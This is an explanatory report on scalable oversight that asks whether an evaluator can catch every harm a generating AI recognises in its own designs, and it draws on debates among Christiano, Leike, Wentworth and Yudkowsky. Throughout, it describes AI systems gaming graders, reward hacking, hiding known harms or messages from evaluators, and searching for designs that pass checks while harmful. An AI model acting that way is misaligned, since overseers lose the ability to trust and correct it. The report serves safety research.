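# Can an evaluator detect every harm that a generating system recognises in its own designs?

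## What is being asked, and of whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many things that someone else must accept or refuse, such as computer programs, contracts, engineering plans, new materials, and research results. In this report, the *generator* is the system that proposes such a thing, and a *design* is whatever it proposes for use. The *evaluator*, which may be a person, another AI system, or both working together, judges the design before anyone uses it or rewards the generator for it.

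Evaluation is easy when the evaluator knows the job better than the generator. But a person looking at a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, may have no idea whether the move is good. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce DeepMind's plan for supervising such systems. Other kinds of work are also becoming hard for people to judge. In October 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the training method behind today's chatbots, predicted that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, 2026).

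Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for both this problem and the methods meant to solve it, which aim to let a weaker evaluator reliably judge a stronger system, usually with help from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as making good use of limited human supervision in training, and Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may outdo us at most of the skills a task requires. The emphasis has moved from people's limited time to their limited ability. The same paper reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

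### The claim

Suppose a water company has an AI system, the generator, design a coating to keep its steel pipes from rusting. In a year-long acceptance test, the company's engineers coat a length of pipe, run water through it and measure the corrosion. The coating passes easily. But the generator's model of the chemistry also predicts that the coating will slowly break down and, after ten years, release a contaminant into the drinking water. The engineers don't look that far ahead, so they accept the coating.

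The contaminant is a *recognised harm*, meaning a harmful feature or side effect that the generator's own knowledge or computation represents. The engineers' acceptance is a *false pass*. The claim at issue is that an evaluator can rule such cases out altogether:

*For every design, and for every harm in it, if the generator recognises the harm, the evaluator flags it.*

Let K(d) be the set of harms that the generator recognises in design d, and F(d) the set that the evaluator flags. The claim is that K(d) is contained in F(d) for every d. It is false if the generator recognises that even one coating will leach and the evaluator does not flag it. Harms that the generator does not recognise do not affect whether the claim is true.

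An evaluator who rejects every coating for every conceivable fault satisfies the claim trivially but is no use to a water company, so any interesting version also requires the evaluator to approve sound designs. The evaluator must also flag the harm itself. If engineers reject a coating that leaches only because it smells, they have avoided the harm by luck, and the generator's next formula may be odourless and leach just as much.

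This claim is easily confused with two weaker ones, neither of which rules out the company buying a leaching coating. The first is that the company's checks catch 99 in every 100 leaching coatings picked at random. A generator does not pick at random. If it searches through 10,000 leaching formulas for a high score, about 100 will get past the checks, and the search will tend to settle on one of those. The second is that leaching coatings score worse on average, say 40 points against 70 for sound ones. The company buys the coating with the highest score, which can leach whatever the averages are.

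Deterrence is a more serious substitute for detecting every harm. Suppose the company audits one in ten accepted coatings, chosen at random, thoroughly enough to reveal any leaching. The generator gains one unit of reward when a leaching coating gets through and loses L units when an audit exposes it. Proposing such a coating then yields an average reward of 0.9 − 0.1L, which is negative if L exceeds 9. Nine in ten leaching coatings would still go undetected if proposed, but a generator that weighs rewards this way has no reason to propose any. For many purposes that would be good enough. However, it assumes that the audit finds the harm, so the original question still applies to the audited coatings.

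### What it means for a model to know

Philosophers have long argued about whether a machine can know anything, but the claim needs only a working answer, which Shah and colleagues supply. On their account, a system knowingly causes harm when its output has an *intrinsic reason* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system can in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It is enough if researchers could train a *probe* to predict it. A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

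By this standard, the generator recognises the harm in the coating if the ten-year figure is anywhere in its activations, even if its written answers never mention it. Researchers call such knowledge *latent*. By contrast, a system might tell a usually funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, without having been told about the funeral. Shah and colleagues class that as a mistake, as they do the creation of a new compound whose destructive properties surprise its designer, and they look to ordinary safety engineering for the remedy.

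DeepMind's definition is loose about harms that a generator could predict but hasn't. A generator may have every reaction constant it needs to predict a contaminant, yet never run the calculation past year one. The definition seems to cover this case because the generator could predict the contaminant "in principle", though it hasn't recognised the harm in the everyday sense. A question about year ten might prompt it to do the calculation.

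### Why the evaluator might miss it

The engineers may lack information. If the generator uses laboratory data about how the coating ages, and the company has never seen those data, a data sheet would solve the problem.

Or they may have the formula, the data and the equations but lack the computing power to simulate ten years of slow chemistry in flowing water before they have to decide. They need a bigger computer rather than a data sheet, or a short proof of the result that they can check on the computer they have.

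The third, more awkward possibility is that the engineers have all the data and the finished simulation but still do not understand which result is the harm. Suppose the simulation gives concentrations for thousands of substances, and the concentration of one fragment that no chemist has named starts to rise slowly in year eight. The engineers have this result but do not understand that it is the harm. Shah and colleagues expect real cases of this kind, in which a system acts on statistical patterns in a huge dataset or on concepts that have no short description in ordinary language.

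The difference between knowing more than a judge and reasoning better affects how far experiments can be trusted. Researchers cannot yet test a person against a system that is better than people at everything, so they imitate the gap, often by hiding from the judge a text that the AI debaters can read. As Shah and colleagues point out, hiding a text does not weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas a future system may also reason better than its judge and be more persuasive. Researchers can instead use a weaker AI model as the judge, which creates a gap in reasoning too, but that judge may be unable to follow the arguments at all.

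A more intelligent evaluator does not automatically do better. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* describes a weak system that solves a Sudoku but hands over only part of the solution. A much more intelligent overseer can solve the same puzzle, but its solutions mostly differ from the one the weak system found, so it cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to a full solution.

### Three ways to reach the harm

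The engineers can test the coating without the generator's data or computing power, because the chemistry happens in the pipe itself. However, the test takes ten years. Heat speeds up ageing, but it may also cause reactions that never happen in cold water, or fail to cause the one that matters. Whoever plans the test must also think to measure the water, not only the rust. People who test AI systems themselves face the same difficulty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on how bad the system's behaviour can be.

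They can also ask the generator. This is central to *informed oversight*, in which the evaluator can find out whatever the generator knows about its output. Asked for the main side effects of its plan, the generator either describes them or hides them. According to Shah and colleagues, a decision to hide them would show up in its internal computation, but someone still has to inspect that computation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the position of a person who relies on the conversation alone, questioning the one model whose answer they must accept or reject. Experimenters call this arrangement *consultancy*. When they had people play the consultant and the judge, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

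A second AI system can do some of the questioning. DeepMind's example is a contract of several thousand pages, which would take expert lawyers a very long time to check against what the client wanted. If another system trained to find flaws points to a few bad lines, a lawyer can judge those lines quickly. Debate, in which two equally strong systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, builds on the same idea. For this to work with the coating, the critic would have to point out the entry for year ten, and the engineers would have to understand what it means.

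Finally, they can inspect the generator's internal workings with a probe or another tool. This does not depend on honest answers, but Arbital notes that an overseer who can see another system's thought processes must also understand something about how that system thinks. In 2025 Shah and colleagues judged research of this kind too young to check whether a model's explanation of an answer matched the reasoning behind it.

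### Why it matters for training

A false pass on a single purchase results in one bad coating, but evaluators are also used to train generators, and there a false pass teaches the generator to favour similar designs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano helped to invent, people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that rate highly. The training algorithm receives the verdict but no information about the coating's tenth year. If the leaching formula resists rust slightly better in its first twelve months, each round of training moves the generator a little further towards formulas that leach, even if nobody intends any harm.

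Shah and colleagues describe a coding system that earns reward according to how many of its code changes human reviewers approve. It learns to write efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and it takes shortcuts where the reviewers are unlikely to notice. OpenAI calls a model's behaviour *reward-seeking* when the model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) produced such a model at Anthropic by training it on 80 environments with gameable grading, and found that it looked aligned in evaluations without a clear grader.

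Developers penalise the cheating they catch, but Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the penalty sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. The newest models cheat less. Across 25 scenarios, the security company Gray Swan measured a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Gray Swan still wants a rate very close to zero because agents get chances to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

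Christiano had stated the requirement on the evaluator four years earlier, in a December 2022 exchange with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, published as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*. They argued over whether AI assistants could help people supervise stronger AI. Christiano wanted an evaluation so dependable that the system being trained could count on a low reward for "any bad action (i.e. one it knows that we wouldn't like on reflection)". This requirement is as universal as the claim about the coating, but a little easier to meet, because the action only has to receive a low reward and nobody has to name the harm.

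Alfour's objection has the same structure as the one-year test. Suppose the supervisors can judge plans well for up to a day ahead, but the planning system learns to plan years ahead. It then proposes something that goes wrong only later, and the supervisors approve it. Christiano replied by asking what would improve the planner without improving the supervisor, since in his scheme the two are parts of one model and learn from the same data. He wanted a supervisor whose answers are at least as correct as the planner's implicit beliefs. He worried that the planner might implicitly understand a consequence of its plan while the supervisor failed to use that understanding in its answers.

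DeepMind's 2025 statement of the aim sets a higher standard for human judgment. Shah and colleagues, who call the field *amplified oversight*, want feedback on each output to be as good as that of a person who understood all the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit on the right decision. Both conditions are necessary. For example, engineers could learn everything the generator knew about the coating and still approve it because they misjudged how much contaminant is safe to drink.

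### When the generator has no limits

As the generator improves, it recognises more of the harms in its designs. Its chemistry model predicts effects ten years out, then fifty, then the odd interaction with one town's unusually acidic water. Better reasoning cannot supply a fact that nobody gave it, such as the funeral, but a generator with no limit on what it can find out or compute would miss nothing. "Every recognised harm" would then mean every harm there is. The claim would also cover the honest mistakes it used to leave aside, and an evaluator who satisfied it would detect every harm in anything the generator proposed, while being no cleverer than before. The generator would at least have the knowledge, if the evaluator could get at it.

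Shah and colleagues at DeepMind write that their approach need not work for arbitrarily capable systems, because they expect progress to be gradual enough that they can plan for the next several steps in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. They allow for a wide range of difficulty, from current methods being largely sufficient to effective oversight of a superhuman system being impossible.

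## The argument over whether checking is easier than making

Many people who expect a weak evaluator to be able to supervise a strong generator start from the everyday observation that judging a thing takes less skill than making it. Someone who could never build a phone can tell which of two phones has the better battery. If the same is true of everything a generator might design, an evaluator can be somewhat less capable than the generator and still supervise it.

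Christiano made a very broad version of the claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Asked for examples, he said that it is easier to confirm that general relativity explains the observations than to invent it, and easier to run experiments on a quantum computer than to build one. He also said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea they would never have had. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy, but conceded that other people's intuitions differ there.

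In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed that AI systems do most of this research while people check it. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike's plan relied on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. As evidence, he noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that employers judge a year's work in far less than a year.

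Leike's most interesting figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once sent the same papers to two separate committees. By his estimate a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still have agreed 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). It also doesn't show that the committees found the papers' flaws, since both could have missed the same ones. And most authors were presumably trying to write good papers, not to hide flaws from reviewers.

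Leike himself listed exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than making. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them in a laboratory, so the market fills with products that contain unhealthy contaminants or too little of the active ingredient. The water company is in a similar position with its coating. Leike also warned that designs built to deceive may be much harder to check. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would approve the training code.

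### What P and NP have to do with it

Leike's formal argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a school must fit 100 exams into three sessions so that no pupil has two at once. There are 3¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and finding one that works can be extremely hard. Checking a finished timetable is easy, because a clerk only has to look for clashes in each pupil's exams.

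*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems, like this one, in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly from scratch. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems in NP have no quick method of solution, so checking is easier than finding for those problems.

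But a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP therefore means that some problems with easily checked solutions are harder to solve than to check. It doesn't imply anything about how many real tasks are like this.

The difficulty of checking also depends on which answer needs checking. You can show that a good timetable exists by producing one, but to show that none exists you may have to rule out all 5 × 10⁴⁷, and nobody knows a kind of short evidence that would always do instead. Showing that a coating is harmful resembles the easy case, since one substance and one date are enough, whereas showing that it is harmless means covering every substance, every year and every town's water. The theory is therefore much more useful to an evaluator who has been shown a flaw than to one who must establish that there is none.

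Many practical tasks don't fit this theory. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has argued with Christiano about this for years, gives the example of buying a fridge. He cannot write a formal test that only the best fridge for him, by his own long-term values, would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a fridge was the best would not help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. Another participant answered that the difficulty has nothing to do with computing power, since nobody has stated a problem for a computer to solve. That seems right, so neither side can settle the argument by appealing to P and NP.

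### The program that halts

Wentworth's best-known counterexample concerns whether a computer program eventually finishes or runs for ever. Making a program that finishes is easy, since one that prints "hello" will do, but checking whether a program finishes is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can give the right answer for every program. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

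The comparison is a little unfair because it sets making one program against judging all of them. Christiano's reply goes further, using the example of a buyer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile delivered is 6.000001 inches tall, the buyer would need very precise instruments to check it, but can simply ask for a taller one. In the same way, an evaluator who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a proof, or for a program where the answer is obvious.

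This is a good reply to the halting example, but an evaluator that insists on evidence will reject some sound designs. Leike describes an AI system that writes code relying on a hunch, which it can't support with evidence, that a certain number is prime. The evaluator rejects the code, which is right if the system is sneaking in a bug but wasteful if the hunch is correct. The evaluator will reject more sound designs as the generator's unexplained hunches get better.

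The reply works because the evaluator can tell when it is unsure, as it would be about a program whose behaviour nobody can predict or a pile of sand on the borderline. The engineers, however, have no doubts about the leaching coating. It passes every test they thought of, so they have no reason to send it back. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* similarly divided hard-to-check outputs into those that leave the reviewer unsure and those that leave the reviewer confident and wrong. The commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely meet the second kind, but admitted that bugs still get through code review. Wentworth worries that a generator working against the evaluator would search for outputs of the second kind.

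Christiano answers by applying the same principle again. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole but easy to confirm a correct report of one, so the evaluator should have other AI systems look for holes and report them. This helps because the evaluator again only has to check an answer, as with the timetable, but it relies on some system finding the flaw and reporting it. As one critic pointed out, a cycle of reports and repairs ends when the reports stop, and the evaluator then has to decide whether that means no flaws remain.

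There is also a valid formal argument that checking can never be harder than making if the evaluator has as much computing power as the generator, because it could then run the generator's own method and see what comes out. The difficulty is that the evaluator has less computing power.

### Yudkowsky's claim about stronger systems

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the Yudkowsky essay that Christiano was answering, argues that people cannot check the outputs that matter most. A stronger system searches among options that people never consider, and the consequences of its proposals depend on a world that people only partly understand. A plan that achieves something people cannot already do must use some fact they don't know, so they cannot work out all its effects from their own knowledge.

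Yudkowsky compares people checking a powerful system's plan to people in the thirteenth century studying the correct design of an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physical laws they haven't discovered. He concludes that no output could both save the world and be checkable by people beforehand. He argues that if you can foresee everything a system's plan will do, the system is much weaker than people in that field, since you couldn't guarantee that even for a plan made by a hostile person as clever as you.

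The argument shows that people will not foresee every effect of a stronger system's plans, but they may still be able to check some things that matter. The thirteenth-century buyers could feel that the air was cold. A computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows without understanding the idea behind it, as one did in November 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude. But the buyers could not have asked whether the refrigerant would damage the ozone layer, because they did not know the layer existed. Detecting a harm often requires the evaluator to know what to look for, whereas a proof checker is given the rules it must apply.

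Christiano called Yudkowsky's position "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He objected to the assumption that everything depends on one decisive act. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by contributing to alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. He expects large projects to consist of smaller tasks with quick feedback and to involve many people at first. He also thinks it quite possible that AI systems will build most of their scientific knowledge by explicit reasoning and experiment, in a way that human scientists would recognise.

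That last point seems to me to be their real disagreement. A chemist could follow the generator's reasoning if it learned what happens to the coating in its tenth year from reaction rates and experiments, but there may be no reasoning that a chemist could follow if it learned this from a statistical pattern that matches no concept in chemistry.

### Is a convincing proposal easier to produce than a good one?

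Christiano and Wentworth discussed a related question in a 2022 exchange about using AI systems to do alignment research. Wentworth argued that, of all possible ten-page documents, some would convince a human reviewer that they contain a good alignment proposal, but far fewer would both convince the reviewer and be good, because each complicated extra requirement cuts the number of documents exponentially.

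Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A promising document picked at random then has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being correct. More review time helps less than one might hope. The same participant guessed that 2³⁰⁰ bad proposals might survive the quick look a training process allows, and that 2¹⁵⁰ might survive five years of study by Christiano.

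Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to human authors, and would imply that nearly everything people write to persuade an expert is persuasive but bad, which he thought only partly true. He also found it suspicious that the reviewer's skill hardly affects the calculation. He guessed that fooling the reviewer is easier when the evaluation is short, but that with a long evaluation and well-informed critics it soon becomes easier just to do good work. Elsewhere he gave the example of a firm that tries its hardest to make something people will *think* is a useful computer chip, and said it will typically end up making a useful chip.

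Wentworth answered that human authors can rely on more than the reviewer's approval, because they can observe their own reasoning and trust the process that produced the proposal. An AI system might reason so differently from people that faking a readable account of its thinking would be easier than actually reasoning that way.

The counting argument gives the odds for a generator that cares only about approval and has no other reason to produce good proposals. People do have other reasons, so the argument fails for them. With chips, the easiest way to win approval is to design a good chip, because buyers can run programs on it and see how fast it is. The water company has no similar protection. A formula that resists rust for a year and stays safe for fifty has to meet more conditions than one that only resists rust for a year, so harmful formulas may well be easier to find.

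Leike, who took part in the same exchange, separated two claims that people often confuse. The strong claim is that people can tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Although Leike is a well-known advocate of checking AI research, he thought this was unlikely to be true, though it might hold for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. The claim that an evaluator can catch *every* recognised harm is a version of the strong claim.

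### Random designs and chosen designs

Much of this dispute depends on how designs reach the evaluator. Suppose the water company's engineers miss 1% of harmful coatings. If they receive 10,000 coatings picked at random, 200 of them harmful, they will catch 198 and accept two. If they also accept every sound coating, about one in 4,900 of the coatings they buy will leach, a rate most companies would be content with.

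Now suppose the generator can identify which harmful formulas the tests miss and submits only those. The engineers will miss every one, even if they are as careful as before.

The generator doesn't need perfect knowledge of the tests to raise the false pass rate. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 leaching formulas would pass. Suppose the generator's forecast correctly picks out 90 of those 100 and wrongly picks out 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 formulas. If it submits only these 189, 90 pass. The false pass rate for harmful designs rises from 1% to 48%, even though about half of the formulas it picked fail.

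If the generator can't predict which harmful formulas will pass but has a copy of the tests, it can try formulas until one does. If the evaluator misses 1% of harmful formulas, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen ones passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 formulas and 99% for 459. If the evaluator misses only one in a million, the generator needs about 4.6 million formulas for a 99% chance. That is a big improvement if each attempt takes substantial resources, but it makes no difference against a generator with no limits, where only an evaluator that never misses would be safe.

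The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's suggestion to reject a doubtful design and ask for another. Suppose the evaluator accepts half of the sound designs it sees and 1% of the harmful ones, and keeps asking until it accepts one. The chance that the accepted design is harmful depends heavily on what share of the generator's designs are harmful.

| Share of proposals that are sound | Chance that the accepted design is harmful |
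|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 66% |
| None | 100% |

So asking for another design after a rejection is sensible when the generator is mostly trying to help. But if it never submits a sound design, each rejection gives it another chance to find an unsound one that the evaluator will accept.

This argument assumes that the misses are systematic, meaning that the same formulas would get through if they were checked again. If a tired engineer misses a random 1% of harmful coatings, the generator can't predict which ones, and a second engineer with the same miss rate who checks independently brings the rate down to 0.01%. But if every engineer stops looking after one year, adding more engineers won't catch harms that appear later. Adding different checks, or checks the generator can't predict, therefore helps more than repeating a good one.

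### What each side would count as evidence

Christiano has said he would change his mind if he saw software with a vulnerability that remains hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. He argues that software is a good place to look because anyone who doubts a reported vulnerability can watch somebody exploit it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see whether anyone can produce them on purpose. I think Christiano has the better argument here, but his test concerns flaws that somebody has already reported, and it leaves open whether anybody would report them in the first place.

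In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth predicts that if you pick one of your possessions at random and research it deeply, you will usually find it is bad in ways you hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see, and he expects delegated alignment research to have the same problem. He calls the prediction very testable but laborious to test, since it takes many such investigations.

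People closer to Christiano's view did not accept the description. One of them, Mark Xu, wrote that it was "not a good characterization" of Christiano's views. Another reply pointed out that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is *easy*, whereas the claim in dispute is that checking is *easier* than making. A fridge with hidden faults is a counterexample only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing the faults. The reply is right about the general principle, but Wentworth answered that a single property can be enough to cause disaster if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His candidates are strategic deception and whether a system builds another AI. An evaluator who must catch every recognised harm is in the position he describes, so it isn't enough for checking to be easier than making.

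The argument has since moved on to which parts of research people can check. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) prompted another exchange with Wentworth. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles biology or physics, where experiments correct people's judgments, and that the parts resembling philosophy are harder to evaluate. Wentworth replied with a problem he already has with chatbots. When he asks one what is missing from an analysis, he can usually verify a specific omission but not an answer that nothing is missing.

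Leike, now at Anthropic, had become more optimistic by January 2026, but his *Alignment is not solved* (2026) explains the limits of that optimism. People can still read and understand what today's models produce. Once they can't, he writes, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on supervising hard tasks without clear criteria of success, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. He hopes to avoid the worst of this by first building an AI researcher that is only about as good as a person, so that people can still follow its work. A commenter objected that if the researcher and its checkers are closely related models, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

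*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence so far for Leike's side. AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each, although the humans had no chance to refine theirs.

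So on these tasks people can delegate the research and check the result. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works, which they contrast with tasks where flawed human judgment could miss errors. They also found that when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A method can pass one check completely and leave the underlying fault in place, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

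## What the evaluator would need to know

As the Sudoku fragment showed, an evaluator can be cleverer than the generator and still miss something the generator knows, because it may never have followed the same line of thought. Christiano described this as the *informed oversight problem* in 2016 and returned to it in 2019. He imagined a strong evaluator that tries to reward a weaker generator most for doing its job as well as it can. The evaluator may have trouble grading the result even though it could do the job itself.

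In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders retells Christiano's best-known counterexample, about plagiarism. The generator must write an original critical essay and may use a library for research. It copies its argument from an obscure book. The evaluator thinks the essay is excellent, but to check whether it is original, it would have to find the same book, and it has time to read only a small part of the library.

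Suppose the library holds ten million books and the evaluator can read 1,000. If it picks them at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. Reading ten times as fast would raise that to 1 in 1,000. But if the evaluator has a list of the books the generator opened, it can read those and be sure. A little information about how the generator wrote the essay helps more here than a great deal of extra ability.

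Multiplication produces the same difficulty without a library. In one common kind of encryption, the public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Suppose the generator makes a key from two 300-digit primes but takes one of them from a private list of a million. Anyone with the list can break the key with at most a million divisions. Multiplying the primes by the method taught in schools takes the generator about 90,000 single-digit multiplications. The evaluator gets only the 600-digit product, which looks like any other key. Trying every possible divisor could take up to 10³⁰⁰ divisions, and the best published methods are still far too slow. The evaluator can make secure keys itself, but those come from other primes and reveal nothing about this key.

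Arbital illustrates the general form of the problem with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and with pictures of cats. If the evaluator cannot tell which pictures contain a hidden message, it has to give them all the same score, so the generator loses nothing by hiding a message.

Making the generator explain itself works when the explanation would show that its output is good. For example, it can show that a fragment of a Sudoku is correct by completing the puzzle. A comment under Arbital's entry points out that the cat pictures are different, because a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it contains none. If a picture does contain a message, the generator has the proof the evaluator needs, but revealing it would lower the generator's score.

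Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, examines a scheme that adds a bonus for informative explanations to the evaluator's score. Suppose the leaching coating earns 80 points if the engineers don't know about the leaching and 20 if they do, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 30. The generator would then get 50 points for explaining the leaching, but 80 for staying silent. A bonus above 60 would make explaining the better choice. But the generator also chooses the design, so it would then favour designs that leave it a lot to explain, whether or not they are good.

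The evaluator could instead refuse everything it does not fully understand, but it would then reject sound designs too, as with Leike's unproved prime. Christiano describes an AI system that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way because of a physics argument that no person can follow. If people always refuse such proposals, they permanently lose a large range of useful designs. There is also no clear class of designs that people understand, since they can foresee only some of any design's consequences.

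### Knowing whatever the generator knows

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) defines an evaluator that would not have these blind spots. Informally, it is better informed than any simpler computation. Christiano calls the precise version of this property *ascription universality* because it depends on how an observer ascribes beliefs to a machine.

It is easy to find out what the evaluator believes, since people can ask it and accept the answer. The generator may lie, or may have no words for what it has worked out, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs. For example, an observer who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. If a program prints 1 for some number, and would have printed 0 if the number were not prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. The main restriction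 is that the hard work must not happen in the inference itself, so a program that answers "yes" to every question does not count as knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true.

One commenter objected that nobody can in general deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how rational it is. Christiano's definition doesn't require choosing the right deduction, because the evaluator has to match the beliefs that every reasonable method would ascribe to the generator. The definition is therefore at least as demanding as Shah and colleagues' test, under which a system can know something it cannot put into words.

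The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too much to ask that the evaluator be more accurate about everything. Even someone who learns a true fact will change some of their estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore takes the point of view of an observer and asks whose beliefs the observer would adopt after hearing both sides. The evaluator *epistemically dominates* the generator if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

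𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here 𝔼 is the observer's expectation, 𝔼¹ the evaluator's and 𝔼² the generator's. Let X be the concentration of contaminant in the water company's pipes in year ten, in micrograms per litre. Suppose an observer learns that the evaluator expects 0.1 and the generator expects 5. If the evaluator dominates the generator, the observer should expect 0.1. That is sensible only if the evaluator has already considered whatever led the generator to expect 5 and has good reason to reject it. If learning the generator's expectation would raise the observer's even to 1, the generator knows something the evaluator has missed.

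No single evaluator can epistemically dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano therefore defines a family of evaluators, with an evaluator A[C] suited to the size of each computation C. The family is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He hopes that A[C] need be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, it might have *kn* steps when the generator has *n*, where *k* is a constant a little above 1. If he is right, the evaluator needs only a fixed ratio of advantage, but it must still grow with the generator. An evaluator of fixed size, such as a committee of engineers, would therefore fall behind a generator that grows without limit, unless something else compensates.

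Christiano also distinguishes an ideal version from a practical one. In the ideal version, the evaluator searches perfectly and needs to know only how complex C is. In the practical version, the evaluator can use C itself as a hint. It might read a transcript of the generator's computation, or train alongside the generator and share its internal activations. The list of books in the plagiarism example is such a hint.

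A universal evaluator would nearly satisfy the claim about recognised harms. In Christiano's example, C proposes a computer with a backdoor that an attacker can use to take it over, and A[C] knows about the backdoor if it will work. But the guarantee is weaker than the claim in two ways. First, dominance describes what an observer should expect, so a generator may still trick the evaluator by luck, when an assumption that the evaluator reasonably thought silly turns out to be true. Anyone who searches through enough generators will find a lucky one, so Christiano would apply the definition to the whole process, including the search. Second, the guarantee depends on who the observer is. An observer who knows little chemistry might expect an evaluator to cope with the coating when a chemist could see that the evaluator won't.

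### Which generators are hard to match

Some generators reason in ways that an evaluator can follow. For example, a program might predict well because it draws conclusions from a few rules about how substances react. An evaluator that can see the program's training data can check that the rules explain the data, conclude that they are probably true, and then repeat the deductions.

The evaluator's task is harder if a program predicts the coating's behaviour by simulating every atom in the pipe. Christiano gives the example of a simulated room with two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation determines what Alice believes about Bob, but the computer stores only the positions of atoms. To match the simulation, the evaluator needs a *bridging hypothesis*, a rule that translates facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano suggests searching for the translation that best explains the high-level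 facts people already know. He hopes this search would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

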